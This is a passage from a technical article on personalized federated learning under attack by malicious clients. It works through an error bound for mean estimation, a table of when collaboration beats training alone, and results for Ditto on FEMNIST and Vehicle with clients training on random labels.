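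It would be more useful to report the share of honest clients whose accuracy falls below what they would get by training alone, and how far the worst of them fall. This matters particularly under attack, because attackers can concentrate on one group. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) analyzes twelve benchmarks and finds a related gap. The federated benchmarks track overall performance and often miss failures such as a collapse in fairness between clients.

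### When collaboration still pays under attack

Collaboration helps most when clients have few examples. Werner and colleagues tested an extreme case without attackers, in which each client had to find ten unknown numbers from nine equations. No client can solve this alone, however long it trains, but two clients from the same group can because together they have 18 equations. Their method beat local-only training, and with 16 clients per group it did almost as well as it would have if the groups had been given.

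Attackers reduce this advantage without necessarily removing it. In the mean-estimation problem of Allouah and colleagues, a client's own estimate has an expected squared error of v = σ²/m. Let τ² be the variance of the honest clients' true means and d the distance of this client's true mean from their average. If the client gives weight λ to a robust aggregate with coefficient κ, and there are many honest clients, its expected squared error is at most

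$$\left(\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2v+\lambda^2d^2}+\lambda\sqrt{\kappa(\tau^2+v)}\right)^2 .$$

The first root covers the client's own noise and the mismatch with other clients. The second is the most that attackers can add, even if they always push in the direction in which the client is already wrong. For small λ, the bound is below v exactly when κ(τ² + v) is below v, which means

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}>\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,\tau^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\kappa<1 .$$

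So a client is sure to benefit if the noise in its own estimate is large enough compared with the differences between honest clients. The next table uses the earlier numbers (σ² = 225, τ² = d² = 4 and κ = 0.25, the lowest possible value with 100 attackers among 600 clients).

| Examples per client | Error alone | Best λ | Guaranteed error with that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 0.76 | 23.8 |
| 20 | 11.25 | 0.48 | 8.6 |
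| 100 | 2.25 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1.13 | 0 | 1.13 |

The guaranteed benefit disappears at about 169 examples. Allouah and colleagues' formula never gives λ = 0 in this problem, because it minimizes a looser bound that does not account for how the attack can align with the client's own error.

The condition κ < 1 also requires attackers to make up less than a third of all clients, however little data each client has, because κ is at least f/(n − 2f). The guarantee does not cover the aggregation rule used in Allouah and colleagues' simulations, because the proven bound on κ for that rule is at least 2. Collaboration still helped in those simulations when the attackers flipped signs.

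Personalized models have a much better chance of beating training alone when attacks are weaker. With 80% of FEMNIST clients training on random labels, Ditto still reached 67.2% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for training alone. Without attackers, collaboration raised accuracy by 21 points on this dataset, and the poisoned labels removed only part of that gain. On Vehicle, collaboration added only about 4 points without attackers, and the same attack by the same share of clients left Ditto 2.3 points behind training alone.
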